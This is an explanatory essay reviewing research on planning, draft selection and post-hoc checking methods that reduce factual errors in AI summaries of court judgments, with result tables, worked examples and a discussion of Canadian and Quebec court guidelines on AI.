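| Events | claimant – suffered – injury on 3 April 2018; claimant – sued – in the High Court on 4 March 2020; court – held – claim in time |

An *entity chain* lists names, dates and sums in the order the summary will mention them. In *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization*, Narayan, Zhao and colleagues (2021) trained models to write the chain first and then the summary. They tested the method on news, conversations and legislation. A program can easily edit the chain. When the researchers removed hallucinated entities from it and had the model write from the rest, the summaries became more faithful by both automatic measures and human judgment.

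An entity chain doesn't record what happened on each date. A model using the chain in the table could write "The High Court heard the case on 4 March 2020", which is false even though the court and the date are both in the plan. The event plan makes this mistake less likely because it ties the date to the verb "sued". Each event is usually a *subject-verb-object triple*, which records who did what to whom.

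Planning with questions also links each detail to its role. In *Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint*, Narayan, Maynez and colleagues (2022) used automatically generated questions and answers as plans, and report that their models were more factual than models without planning.

An argument-structure plan specifies the role of each sentence in the summary but contains no facts. In *STRONG*, Zhong and Litman (2023) used such plans to control the structure of LED's summaries of Canadian decisions by placing a series of labels, such as "issue, conclusion, reason", before the text of the decision. That order is the most common one, used in 54% of the 1,049 expert summaries that annotators had labelled. With summaries of up to 256 tokens, the average SummaC score rose from 0.663 to 0.704.

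However, the labels for each test decision came from the expert's summary, so they indicated roughly how many sentences LED should write. When Zhong and Litman forced LED to write 256 tokens with or without labels, the gap in ROUGE-L shrank from 2.1 points to 0.3. They don't report SummaC scores at equal lengths. Three legal experts also read summaries of five decisions, and their feedback suggested that longer summaries could contain more factual errors. Even when a label prompts a model to include the court's conclusion, the model can still write a lawyer's argument there instead.

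### How CoPERLex works

Santosh and colleagues built CoPERLex around events because a lawsuit tends to involve a few parties who stay the same while the events around them multiply. The system has three stages:

1. MemSum, which picks one sentence at a time, selects up to 45 sentences from the source.
2. Unlimiformer, which can read a source of any length, turns those sentences into an ordered list of subject-verb-object triples.
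3. LED writes the summary from the selected sentences and the list of events.

To train the second and third stages, the researchers needed example plans, which don't come with court judgments. They ran each expert summary through a program called Plumber, which identified what the pronouns referred to and extracted triples from every sentence. The researchers then joined the triples in the order they appeared in the summary. They also needed example selections, so they took the source sentences that shared the most word pairs with the expert summary.

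### Perfect inputs in training, flawed inputs in use

These examples are better than what the system has to work with in practice, when there is no expert summary to draw on. LED then has to write from sentences that MemSum chose and events that Unlimiformer extracted, and both will contain mistakes. Researchers call the resulting weakness *exposure bias*.

Suppose an expert's summary gives August 2002 as the date of a filing. In training, the plan comes from that summary, so it has the same date, and LED can predict the date correctly just by copying the plan. Over thousands of cases, LED learns to copy the plan without comparing it with the selected sentences. In use, Unlimiformer might write "lawsuit – filed – October 2003" in the plan, and LED would copy the wrong date.

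Santosh and colleagues therefore mixed some model-made selections and plans into the training data, but kept the expert's summary as the target. If a model-made plan had the wrong date, LED would predict the summary better by taking the date from the selected sentences than by copying the plan. Mixed training thus discourages the writing model from copying the plan's errors. They trained the plan generator on a similar mix of perfect and model-made selections.

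Bendahman and colleagues fixed a similar weakness in their work on legislation by adding imperfect lists of entities to the training data.

### What each stage added

The table compares AlignScores for the plain LED model, the best of the five single-pass models that Santosh and colleagues tested, and the full system.

| Source | LED | Best single-pass model | CoPERLex |
|---|---|---|---|
| US case files, long summaries | 64.22 | 66.24 | 67.51 |
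| US case files, short summaries | 61.45 | 62.51 | 63.49 |
| Canadian decisions (CanLII) | 63.13 | 65.31 | 66.23 |
| US Supreme Court opinions (SuperSCOTUS) | 56.70 | 57.12 | 59.38 |

CoPERLex scored 2.0 to 3.3 points higher than LED. The researchers report that its lead over the second-best model was statistically significant in every row, but in three of the four rows that lead was only about one point.

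The comparison with LED is least fair on the case files. LED's window holds only about a sixth of an average file, whereas MemSum could select sentences from all of it, so part of the gain probably comes from text that LED never received. Unlimiformer, which doesn't have LED's limit, came within 1.3 points of CoPERLex on the long summaries. The comparison with LED is fairer on single judgments because most of them fit in its window.

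Santosh and colleagues also removed parts of the system and measured the effect:

| Version | Case files, long summaries | Canadian decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Full CoPERLex | 67.51 | 66.23 |
| Selection without a plan | 66.64 | 64.36 |
| Plan without selection | 66.03 | 66.14 |
| LED alone | 64.22 | 63.13 |
| Selection and plan, without mixed training | 63.87 | 63.29 |

The plan alone produced nearly all of the gain on the Canadian decisions, and selecting sentences first added only 0.09 points. Selection helped more on the case files, as one would expect, since they are twenty times as long.

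The last row shows that the gain over LED almost vanishes without mixed training. The two-stage preparation alone scores 0.35 points below LED on the case files and 0.16 above it on the Canadian decisions. Adding stages was therefore not enough to make summaries more faithful; each stage also had to be prepared for the mistakes of the one before it.

In another experiment, the researchers gave LED the source document and an *oracle plan*, which Plumber or another program had extracted from the expert's summary. AlignScore for the long summaries of case files rose to 77.13 with entity chains and 80.71 with Plumber's events, compared with 66.03 when a model had made the plan from the whole file. LED can evidently use a good plan, but the plans it gets in practice are much worse. When Unlimiformer planned from the whole file, its plans had a ROUGE-2 score of only 15.7 against the oracle plans.

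An oracle plan gives LED the facts the expert chose, their order, and some of the expert's wording, so the figure of 80.71 doesn't show what a better planner could achieve. This also makes the comparison between entities and events hard to interpret. An event triple includes more of the expert's sentence than a list of names does, so event plans would probably have done better even if events were no more useful for planning. The researchers did not report the same comparison with model-generated plans.

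The automatic scores are the main evidence for CoPERLex, since no legal experts were available to evaluate its summaries. AlignScore often disagreed with lawyers' ratings of Canadian summaries, so a three-point difference could come from fewer errors, closer copying or both. LED and Unlimiformer are also very small by current standards, and a plan might help a stronger model less.

### The furniture store lawsuit

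Santosh and colleagues illustrate the value of plans with the lawsuit against a furniture company, in which the model without a plan gave the filing date as the date of the settlement. With two kinds of plan, the results were:

| Plan | Relevant part of the plan | What the summary reported |
|---|---|---|
| Entity chain | August of 2002; October of 2003; 25,000 | The employee intervened in the lawsuit in August 2002, and the parties settled in October 2003 |
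| Events | lawsuit – filed – August 2002; lawsuit – resolved – consent decree; resolution – occurred – October 2003 | The lawsuit was filed in August 2002 and resolved by consent decree in October 2003 |

The entity chain included both dates but not what happened in August 2002, so the model filled in the event and got it wrong. The event plan included what happened as well as the dates.

The paper doesn't specify where the two plans came from, but they follow the expert's summary so closely that they may be oracle plans. If so, the example shows that LED can follow a correct plan, but not that the system can make one.

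The event plan also introduced an error that the researchers don't discuss. The expert wrote that the lawsuit concerned "alleged" sexual harassment. The plan shortened this to "controversy – involved – sexual harassment of employee", and the summary also left out "alleged". The summary therefore presents the harassment as fact, although the case ended in a settlement and, going by the expert's account, no court had decided whether it happened. The summary from the entity chain got the August date wrong but reported the harassment as an allegation in the complaint.

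Subject-verb-object plans generally risk losing the word "alleged". In another of the paper's examples, two candidates in Georgia challenged the number of signatures they needed to get on the ballot during the COVID-19 pandemic. The plan presents as fact their claim that requiring the signatures violated the First and Fourteenth Amendments. LED restored "alleging" in the summary, presumably from the source text. A plan for judgments could avoid relying on the model to correct this by including a field for who made each statement, which would keep "tenant argued" separate from "court held".

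The Georgia example also shows how an editor could use a plan. The first summary described a requirement to gather more than 20,000 signatures. The researchers added an event to the plan stating that signatures had to come from 5% of registered voters, and the new summary used that figure. Correcting a dozen short events is easier than rewriting a summary, but LED may be just as likely to reproduce a mistaken edit.

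### Plans for stories and television episodes

Grenander and colleagues found no reliable benefit from planning. They fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, on short stories and transcripts of television episodes. The sources averaged about 7,600 tokens, which is longer than a typical Canadian decision.

The researchers tried question-and-answer plans, plans made of short sentences about major events, and a combination of the two. For training, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the event plans from the reference summaries. In the *end-to-end* version, Phi wrote a plan and then the summary in a single pass. In the *multi-task* version, it learned to write plans and summaries as separate tasks, and after training it wrote only the summary.

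Two of the researchers then read five stories and checked the summaries from each version. Coverage is the share of a story's main events that the summary includes. Faithfulness is the share of the summary's claims that the story supports. The last column gives the share of plan points that appear in the summary.

| Version | Coverage | Faithfulness | Plan points in summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 46.8% | 75.3% | |
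| Question-and-answer plan, end-to-end | 36.8% | 68.0% | 70.0% |
| Event plan, end-to-end | 43.2% | 74.1% | 91.7% |
| Event plan with questions, end-to-end | 37.7% | 71.3% | 97.8% |
| Question-and-answer plan, multi-task | 56.4% | 78.4% | 14.0% |
| Event plan, multi-task | 57.0% | 74.2% | 71.9% |
| Event plan with questions, multi-task | 64.1% | 77.4% | 64.8% |
| Event plan from Claude, end-to-end | 74.2% | 84.6% | 87.8% |

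When Phi wrote an event plan first, it followed the plan closely. But its plans contained invented details about as often as its summaries did, so the planned summaries were no more faithful than the unplanned ones. Some long plans also left little room for the summary within Phi's output limit, which lowered coverage.

The last row gives the results when the researchers replaced Phi's event plans with Claude's. Faithfulness was about 6 percentage points higher than in the next-best version, and coverage was 10 points higher. Compared with the same version of Phi using its own plans, faithfulness was 10 points higher and coverage 31 points higher. However, these were oracle plans, which Claude had made from the reference summaries. Even with these plans, 15% of the claims in Phi's summaries were unsupported. The researchers noticed that Phi would follow the plan for a while and then start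 inventing content.

The study used only five stories, so differences of a few points mean little. Phi's own plans might still help modestly, and the multi-task versions did have higher coverage, but a large gain in faithfulness seems unlikely.

### How errors in a plan reach the summary

A toy calculation shows why a plan can be easy to follow and still not help. Let *p* be the share of plan points that are true, and *w* the chance that the writing model expresses a true point correctly. A share *g* of the summary's statements come from the plan. The model writes the rest without its help, and a share *u* of those are true. If false plan points always produce false statements, then:

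faithfulness of the summary = *g* × *p* × *w* + (1 − *g*) × *u*

Suppose *u* is 75% and *w* is 95%. These values are illustrative and don't come from either study.

| True plan points (*p*) | Faithfulness if 60% of statements come from the plan | Faithfulness if 90% do |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 67% |
| 75% | 73% | 72% |
| 79% | 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 81% | 84% |
| 98% | 86% | 91% |

If the plan is as reliable as an unplanned summary, planning makes the result slightly worse, because the model can add new mistakes when it turns the plan into sentences. Here, about 79% of the plan has to be true for the planned summary to match the accuracy of an unplanned one. Below that level, following the plan more closely makes the summary worse.

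This fits the results for Phi, whose plans were about as unreliable as its summaries. It may also explain why mixed training mattered in CoPERLex. If 75% of the points in a plan are true and the writing model learns to drop half of the false ones, 86% of the points it uses are true, which is enough to turn a small loss into a gain.

The two studies' results are more consistent than they seem. Phi was trained only on Claude's plans and then had to use its own, so its end-to-end version resembles CoPERLex without mixed training. Neither did better than its baseline. Whether mixed training would have helped Phi is unknown.

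The type of source may explain some of the remaining difference. A judge normally states that a party sued and when, so a program can copy the event into a plan. Characters in a television transcript often reveal events indirectly, so the planner has to work out what happened. A court's reasoning may be more like a transcript in this respect. In the flag case, for example, the planner would have to recognize that the court had assumed a state interest was valid without deciding whether it was.

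### Separate steps and disagreeing measures

CoPERLex used a different model for each stage, whereas Phi wrote its plan and summary together. *Enhancing Long Document Long Form Summarisation with Self-Planning* (Du, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) used the same model to test the effect of separating the plan from the summary. The plan was a list of 30 important sentences or points from the source. In one version, the model wrote the list and the summary in a single response. In the other, it wrote the list first, then wrote the summary from a fresh prompt containing the list and the full document.

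The table gives results for US government reports. *FActScore* is the percentage of individual facts in the summary that the source supports, according to GPT-4o mini.

| Model | Measure | No plan | Plan in the same response | Plan in a separate step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SummaC | 53.5 | 59.2 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | FActScore | 78.8 | 88.5 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | SummaC | 48.0 | 46.5 | 65.7 |
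| Qwen3 8B | FActScore | 90.0 | 85.7 | 91.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | SummaC | 48.1 | 50.2 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | FActScore | 90.3 | 86.4 | 90.0 |

For the two Qwen3 models, writing the plan and summary in the same response lowered FActScore by about four points, and planning in a separate step avoided that loss. This supports the idea that doing both at once is too much for some models. Llama, however, had its highest FActScore when it wrote both in one response.

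The two measures differ on how much the separate step helped. For Qwen3 8B, SummaC rose by almost 18 points and FActScore by only one. A list of important sentences encourages copying, which can inflate SummaC. On meeting transcripts, SummaC hardly changed, while FActScore rose by three to five points for each model.

The choice of measure could also explain much of the conflict between CoPERLex and the study of stories. In the story study, Phi's end-to-end question-and-answer plans raised AlignScore from 53.2 to 57.3, a bigger gain than CoPERLex achieved over LED, but human checkers judged the resulting summaries the least faithful of all. Replacing Phi's own event plans with Claude's lowered AlignScore from 52.4 to 50.0 but raised human-judged faithfulness by 10 points. If lawyers checked CoPERLex's summaries, they might find a larger improvement than AlignScore measured, or they might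 find no improvement.

### Planning with newer models

Large models can follow a plan without fine-tuning, but the evidence that they need one is weak. Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, had GPT-4.1 outline a document's subject, goal, style and important content before summarizing it. On three collections of longer texts, none of them legal, the average AlignScore was 80.5 with a plain prompt and 80.7 with a plan, while SummaC fell from 26.5 to 23.2 with the plan.

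These figures may be unreliable. For another prompting method, the paper reports identical faithfulness scores for tests with no examples and tests with two. On one news collection, AlignScore falls from 83 with the plain prompt to 11 with the planned summaries, a drop too large to be believable.

One of their examples shows how a plan can lose a condition. Instructions for cutting vegetables recommended pieces of two to three inches for cooking and allowed longer ones for eating raw. GPT-4.1 summarized each part of the text, used those summaries as a plan, and then recommended two to three inches for everything. In a judgment, the same mistake could turn a rule about one kind of contract into a rule about all contracts.

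Letting a model reason longer before answering did not reliably help either. Yuan and Zhang found that AlignScore and SummaC scores fell as they raised GPT-5's reasoning setting, and results for Gemini 2.5 Flash were mixed. Grenander and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to plan before summarizing, but those prompts worked worse than a plain request for a summary.

In the most relevant test from 2026, *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization*, Elaraby, Elhady and Litman had four Qwen3 models list the issues, reasons and conclusions in Canadian decisions before summarizing them. Another language model then checked what share of the arguments marked by legal experts each summary supported. The researchers compared planning with fine-tuning on 1,000 summaries written by the larger Qwen3 14B. The ranges in the table cover versions with and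 without each model's built-in reasoning.

| Model | No plan | Argument plan | Fine-tuned on a larger model's summaries, no plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 40.8–51.4% | 57.8% | 62.1–62.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.2–53.0% | 62.4% | 71.7–72.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 63.1–63.5% | 67.9% | 74.1–74.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 65.4–65.8% | 69.8% | 78.1–78.4% |

Planning helped every model, but the two largest gained only about four points. Fine-tuning without a plan helped more. GPT-5-mini scored 74.2% with neither planning nor fine-tuning, which suggests that a stronger model gets much of the benefit of planning without it.

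Two other studies from 2026 did not test faithfulness. The three-stage prompt from Deroy and colleagues is partly an argument plan because it groups extracts by their role in the judgment. In *LexChronos*, Tummepalli and Anish (2026) used one small model to extract timelines from Indian judgments and another to score them and suggest corrections. GPT-4 preferred the summaries written from timelines in 75% of cases, but faithfulness was not one of its criteria.

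The judgments in that study were also artificial, written by GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 from timelines, so they are probably easier than real judgments to turn back into timelines. Each event in a timeline has fields for the date, the description, the judge and any precedent, but none for the party who made a claim. A lawyer's argument is therefore recorded like any other event, and only the wording of its description can show that the court never accepted it.

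Elaraby and colleagues counted contradictions of the marked arguments for some of their models. Fine-tuning Qwen3 8B on the larger model's summaries reduced the contradiction rate from about 12% to about 9%. They did not publish the rate for the planned summaries, so it is unclear whether a plan that helps a model include more of the court's reasoning also helps it report that reasoning correctly.

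## Checking and correcting a summary after it is written

A publisher that uses a commercial model usually can't retrain or redesign the model. The publisher can still reword its request, generate several drafts and keep one, or check the finished draft against the judgment.

### Choosing among several drafts

A model can write several summaries of one judgment, and some will contain fewer errors than others. To choose among them, an entailment model estimates how well the judgment supports each summary, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In *Improving Abstractive Summarization of Legal Rulings through Textual Entailment*, Feijo and Moreira (2023) used entailment to choose among summaries of Brazilian rulings.

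If each of five drafts had a 40% chance of containing no errors, and their errors were independent, at least one draft would be error-free 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵). But drafts from the same model often share mistakes. For example, all five of BART's summaries of the car accident story stated that Venus Williams had died.

The scoring model can also select the wrong draft. In Zhong and Litman's test on Canadian decisions, AlignScore ranked the more consistent summary higher in about 74% of pairs, so it might pick the worse of two drafts about a quarter of the time. Entailment scores favour copying, so a draft that copies a party's argument without attributing it could score highest. Selecting drafts by SummaC automatically raises the average SummaC score, so a fair test needs a different measure, preferably lawyers' ratings.

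Elaraby, Zhong and Litman (2023), in *Towards Argument-Aware Abstractive Summarization of Long Legal Opinions with Summary Reranking*, chose drafts by how well they covered the court's reasoning. They used 1,049 Canadian decisions in which annotators had labelled the sentences that state an issue, a reason or a conclusion. The method works as follows:

1. LED learns to summarize three versions of each decision: the plain text, the text with markers around the labelled sentences, and the text with markers that also name each sentence's role.
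2. For a new decision, a classifier predicts the labels, and LED writes summaries from all three versions. Varying the number of partial sentences that beam search keeps produces more drafts.
3. A program joins the predicted issue, reason and conclusion sentences into an extract and calculates each draft's ROUGE-1 overlap with it.
4. The system keeps the draft with the most overlap.

| Method | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
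|---|---|---|---|
| LED, plain text | 47.3 | 22.8 | 44.1 |
| LED, text with role markers | 49.0 | 24.9 | 45.9 |
| Choosing among drafts from text with role markers | 50.9 | 26.1 | 47.7 |
| Full method | 54.1 | 27.0 | 50.1 |
| Full method, with the annotators' labels | 54.3 | 27.0 | 50.8 |

The full method made the summaries more similar to the experts' summaries. Replacing the predicted labels with the annotators' labels hardly changed the scores, so a better classifier would probably add little. Elaraby and colleagues did not measure faithfulness, and they warn that the summaries may still contain non-factual information.

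The labels cover the court's reasons and conclusions but not the lawyers' submissions, so this method could help keep a party's argument from displacing the ruling. However, ROUGE-1 ignores word order, so the program could not distinguish a draft with the right winner from one that swaps the parties. For example, "The court rejected the landlord's claim and allowed the tenant's" gets the same score as "The court rejected the tenant's claim and allowed the landlord's".

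### Telling the model not to hallucinate

Deroy and colleagues (2024) tested two ways to reduce errors in summaries. In the first, they told the models to write complete sentences and added, "Do not have hallucinations and inconsistencies in your summary." In the second, a program replaced suspicious names and numbers in the finished summary. The table shows some results for both methods.

| Judgments and model | Method | SummaC | Names found in the judgment | Numbers found in the judgment | ROUGE-2 |
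|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Original | 0.573 | 90.1% | 95.6% | 0.186 |
| | Instruction | 0.600 | 91.7% | 97.9% | 0.128 |
| | Replacement | 0.605 | 92.9% | 98.4% | 0.192 |
| Indian, text-davinci-003 | Original | 0.635 | 89.5% | 93.2% | 0.195 |
| | Instruction | 0.645 | 92.2% | 96.4% | 0.151 |
| | Replacement | 0.647 | 93.2% | 97.2% | 0.198 |
| UK, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Original | 0.622 | 90.0% | 95.2% | 0.163 |
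| | Instruction | 0.634 | 94.7% | 98.1% | 0.140 |
| | Replacement | 0.635 | 95.7% | 98.6% | 0.167 |

With the instruction, the summaries scored higher on every check against the judgment but had less in common with the experts' summaries. Deroy and colleagues read several and found they contained less key information. The average number of names in GPT-3.5 Turbo's summaries fell from 16.5 to 13.9.

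By a rough calculation from the matching rates in the table, an average summary of an Indian judgment originally had about 14.9 names that were in the judgment and 1.6 that weren't. With the instruction, it had about 12.7 and 1.2. The model therefore dropped about 2.2 matching names and 0.4 unmatched names per summary. Dropping the same number of names at random would have removed only about 0.25 unmatched names, so the instruction made the model somewhat more selective, but most of the names it removed were probably correct.

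A summary may contain fewer errors only because it includes less. One that consists only of "The court dismissed the appeal" can be faithful and still be useless to a lawyer who needs to know why. A faithfulness score should therefore appear next to a measure of how much of the judgment the summary covers.

The gain on the Indian judgments may also be smaller than it looks. The paper prints only one version of the instruction for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which specifies a summary of "at most" a given number of words, whereas the original prompt in the Indian comparison specifies that number of words. With the "at most" wording and no instruction about hallucination, SummaC was 0.608, higher than the 0.600 with the instruction. If the researchers used the printed prompt on both sets of judgments, the instruction did not raise SummaC on the Indian ones. The UK comparison doesn't have this problem. There,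 the instruction raised SummaC by only 0.012, although the share of unmatched names fell by almost half.

Human ratings show a similar trade-off between accuracy and coverage. Three senior law students rated summaries of 25 Indian and 25 UK judgments from 1 to 5, without knowing which system had produced each one. The version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with the longer context window averaged highest for factual accuracy on both sets (4.20 and 4.06) and lowest for informativeness (2.98 and 3.01). The students did not rate summaries produced with the instruction or the replacement program, so the evidence for both methods comes only from automatic scores.

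A perfect automatic score also does not guarantee that readers will find a summary accurate. Summaries made up of copied sentences scored 1.0 on all three automatic checks, but the students rated their factual accuracy at only 3.64 and 3.62. The students agreed less about accuracy than about any other quality they rated, so these averages are imprecise.

### Replacing names and numbers

The replacement program tries to correct errors without removing information. It works in five steps:

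1. List every name and number in the judgment.
2. List every name and number in the summary.
3. Mark those in the summary that don't appear in the judgment.
4. Use BERT, an older language model, to turn each name and number into an *embedding*, a list of values that tends to be similar for similar expressions.
5. Replace each marked item with the item from the judgment that has the most similar embedding. Numbers can only replace numbers.

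The program measures similarity by the angle between two embeddings, *a* and *b*:

cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The result is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. In one case, a summary gave a man's reduced demand for money as Rs 26,500, and the program corrected it to Rs 29,500.

In another of the paper's examples, a summary stated that "the Honorable Chandrasekhar A. Lama" entered a final judgment on February 1, 2020. The program corrected the judge's name to N. Chandrasekhara Aiyar but left the 2020 date, although the case was decades old. A reader who looked up the judge's name would find it in the judgment and might trust the rest of the sentence.

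Most of the improvement in the shares of matching names and numbers was to be expected, because the method replaces items that fail those checks with items that pass. Replacing every unmatched name should have raised the share of matching names to 100%, but it reached only 92.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo on Indian judgments. The program that recognizes names may have picked out different ones in the edited text. The small rise in ROUGE-2 is better evidence that some replacements were right, because ROUGE-2 compares the edited summaries with the experts' summaries.

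The program cannot leave a gap. One summary cited Section 387 of the Indian Penal Code, which was not in the judgment. The program would have had to replace 387 with another number from the judgment, even if none was right. The statement could still be false, but a check for unmatched numbers would no longer flag it. Marking the number for an editor would be safer than replacing it.

The program also can't detect when a summary puts a real name in the wrong role. GPT-3.5 Turbo described four lawyers as convicted of contempt, and the program would not have corrected this because all four names were in the judgment. Deroy and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't correct every error and recommend that a legal expert monitor the summaries.

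### Checking citations against the judgment

Citations to statutes and precedents are easier to check than ordinary names because they follow standard formats. *From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses this regularity in extracting legal issues from Italian tax judgments. For each issue, DeepSeek V3 records the facts, the outcome, the court's reasoning and the legal references, and explains why the judge cited the most important references. It also writes a summary of 100 to 150 words. The researchers processed 328,605 judgments for about $1,150.

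A separate program then checks every item in the list of references. For statutes, cases and administrative guidance, it tries three tests in turn and keeps the reference if it passes any of them:

1. The text of the reference appears in the judgment, ignoring spaces, punctuation and capital letters.
2. A citation parser converts the reference to a standard identifier and finds the same identifier among the judgment's citations.
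3. The reference's number appears in the judgment, with its year within 100 characters.

General legal principles, such as proportionality, have no number or standard identifier. The program keeps a principle only if it finds that principle both in the judgment and on a list of 182 that two tax-law experts compiled.

The experts evaluated the system on 50 judgments:

| | Before the check | After the check |
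|---|---|---|
| References | 264 | 228 |
| Hallucinated references | 31 | 2 |
| Hallucination rate | 11.7% | 0.9% |

The program also removed seven (3%) of the valid references. This is a good result for such a simple method, but the rate of 11.7% overstates how many references DeepSeek invented. Twelve of the 31 references counted as invented were concepts that did appear in the judgment but that the experts did not consider legal principles. Without those, the rate before the check was about 7%. Both references that wrongly passed the check named the wrong court, but their case number and year matched something in the judgment.

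A summary can cite a real source but misdescribe how the judge used it. It might say, for example, that the court followed a precedent when the court had distinguished it (explained why it did not apply). The experts also checked DeepSeek's explanations of why the judge had cited particular sources and found about 81% of them faithful. Almost one in five were therefore unfaithful, even after the program had removed nearly all the invented references.

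The check also accepts a reference from anywhere in the judgment. Piccioli and colleagues note that Italian tax judgments often record precedents that the parties cite but the court does not use in its reasoning. A summary could present one of these as the basis of the decision and still pass the check. The experts considered more than a quarter of the remaining references irrelevant to the issue DeepSeek had attached them to, although most of them appeared in the judgment.

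The program filters only the list of references, so an invented statute could still appear in the text of a summary. Experts gave the summaries an average of 4.74 out of 5 for correctness, but the system missed between 18% and 30% of the issues they had identified, partly because the prompt asked for only the main one or two. Checking the references that the system produces will not recover the missing issues.

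### Linking each statement to its evidence

When a statement in a summary cites a real passage but misrepresents it, someone has to compare the two to catch the error. Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026), in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, built a prototype to help lawyers do this. A deposition is a witness's testimony under oath before trial, and its transcript often runs to hundreds of pages. The prototype contains nine transcripts from civil cases, averaging about 3,760 lines each.

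A language model first extracts the key facts from the transcript as short, self-contained sentences called *nuggets*. Each nugget comes with the page and line numbers of the testimony behind it. Claude 3 Haiku then compares the nuggets with a summary by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and marks each one as present, partly present or missing. When a user clicks a citation, the relevant testimony appears. The prototype can also show two summaries side by side and highlight the facts that only one includes.

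For each citation in a summary, the model checks whether it is accurate, covers the claim and is sufficient to support it. In one example, a summary stated that a life insurance policy was worth $10 million. The cited testimony mentioned the $10 million but did not specify life insurance, so the prototype marked the citation as accurate and covered but insufficient. A check of the number alone would have missed this problem, and a lawyer reading quickly might have missed it too.

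This helps with missing facts as well as wrong ones, but a language model writes the list of nuggets. If the model overlooks an important answer from the witness, the prototype can't report that the summary left it out. The user makes all the edits, but the warnings that guide those edits can be wrong. Farzi and colleagues did not test whether lawyers who used the prototype found more errors or worked faster.

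Most of the facts in a deposition come from one witness. A version for judgments would need to record who made each statement, because a nugget that reads only "the notice was invalid" does not help an editor. The UK Supreme Court's press summaries already give paragraph numbers, and a model could do the same and add the speaker to each reference.

### What courts tell judges about AI

Courts have begun to set rules for their own use of AI, which may include summarizing. The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees Canada's federally appointed judges, published the first edition of its *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts* (Felsky and Eltis, 2024). The guidelines begin with a preamble against delegating judicial decisions. In a survey by the magazine Canadian Lawyer, eleven courts reported that the guidelines had shaped their judges' approach to AI.

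The second edition appeared in October 2026. According to Mach (2026), in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*, it encourages judges to use AI in ways consistent with judicial principles, and its appendix gives examples of appropriate, high-risk and inappropriate uses. When AI provides only administrative, organizational or editorial help, the judge remains solely responsible for the work.

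Individual judges don't usually have to disclose that they used AI, just as they don't have to disclose a law clerk's help. But courts must be open about which tools they use, and should be prepared to explain how they evaluated and approved them. A litigant might learn that a court has approved a summarization tool but not that a judge used it in a particular case. This makes the court's testing more important, because the litigant may have no chance to challenge a misleading summary.

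Quebec's courts adopted stricter-sounding guidelines in September 2026. Saint-Arnaud (2026) reported in *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* that AI may help with certain supporting tasks but may not replace reasoning, deliberation or the assessment of evidence. According to Lee (2026) in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, judges may use AI to rephrase or translate text they have already written and to find information in a specified set of sources, but not to characterize or analyse facts or to draft their reasons.

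Summaries seem to fall on both sides of that line. Judges who use AI to shorten a finished judgment for the public are arguably rephrasing their own text. If they use it to summarize the evidence, the model has to select which facts matter, which is close to analysing them. Confidentiality is also an obstacle because the courts have no approved, secure tool and, under the guidelines, judges should not enter draft judgments into commercial ones.

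Lee also describes the case that preceded these guidelines, in which a Quebec judge used AI to write a decision that cited nonexistent cases. A faithful summary of that decision would repeat those citations, and a citation check like the Italian one would approve them because it looks for each reference in the judgment, not in a database of real cases. For judgments written since AI came into use, a publisher has reason to check references against both.

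### Whether checking leaves any time saved

A lawyer who reads a whole judgment to check a summary has already done much of the work of writing one. The table gives a rough estimate for the average Indian and UK judgments, using illustrative times. It assumes a lawyer reads 200 words a minute and takes an hour to draft a summary. The model's summary has 35 sentences. Checking each one takes a minute after reading the judgment, or a minute and a half if the lawyer has to open a cited passage and read around it.

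| Method | Indian judgment | UK judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Read the judgment and write the summary | 84 minutes | 132 minutes |
| Read the judgment and check the model's summary | 59 minutes | 107 minutes |
| Check only the cited passages | 53 minutes | 53 minutes |

Under these assumptions, reading everything and then checking saves 25 minutes, minus the time spent correcting errors. If the draft needs heavy rewriting, the saving disappears. Checking only the cited passages saves much more time on the UK judgment but just six minutes more on the Indian one, so an editor might as well read shorter judgments in full.

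Farzi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Norkute and colleagues in which highlighting the evidence in the source text reduced the time legal experts spent editing summaries and increased their trust in them. The added trust is a benefit only if the summaries are accurate, and an editor who sees a highlighted passage next to every sentence may assume that the passage supports it.

Checking only the cited passages also misses errors that depend on text elsewhere. If a summary cites the original order for its claim that a prison policy "remains blocked", the editor may never see the later decision that reversed the order. An editor with limited time could check routine facts against the cited passages but read the court's reasoning and final orders in full, since an error there would do the most damage.

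The time saved also depends on how many people use the summary. A legal publisher can pay one editor to check it carefully for thousands of readers. If the publisher leaves the checking to readers, each has to repeat the work, and together they may spend far more time than the model saved.

Lawyers can use unchecked summaries more safely to decide which judgments to read, provided they read a judgment before citing it. Reading it first protects them from citing a case for a rule it doesn't contain, but if a summary wrongly makes a useful case look irrelevant, they will never open the judgment and discover the mistake.
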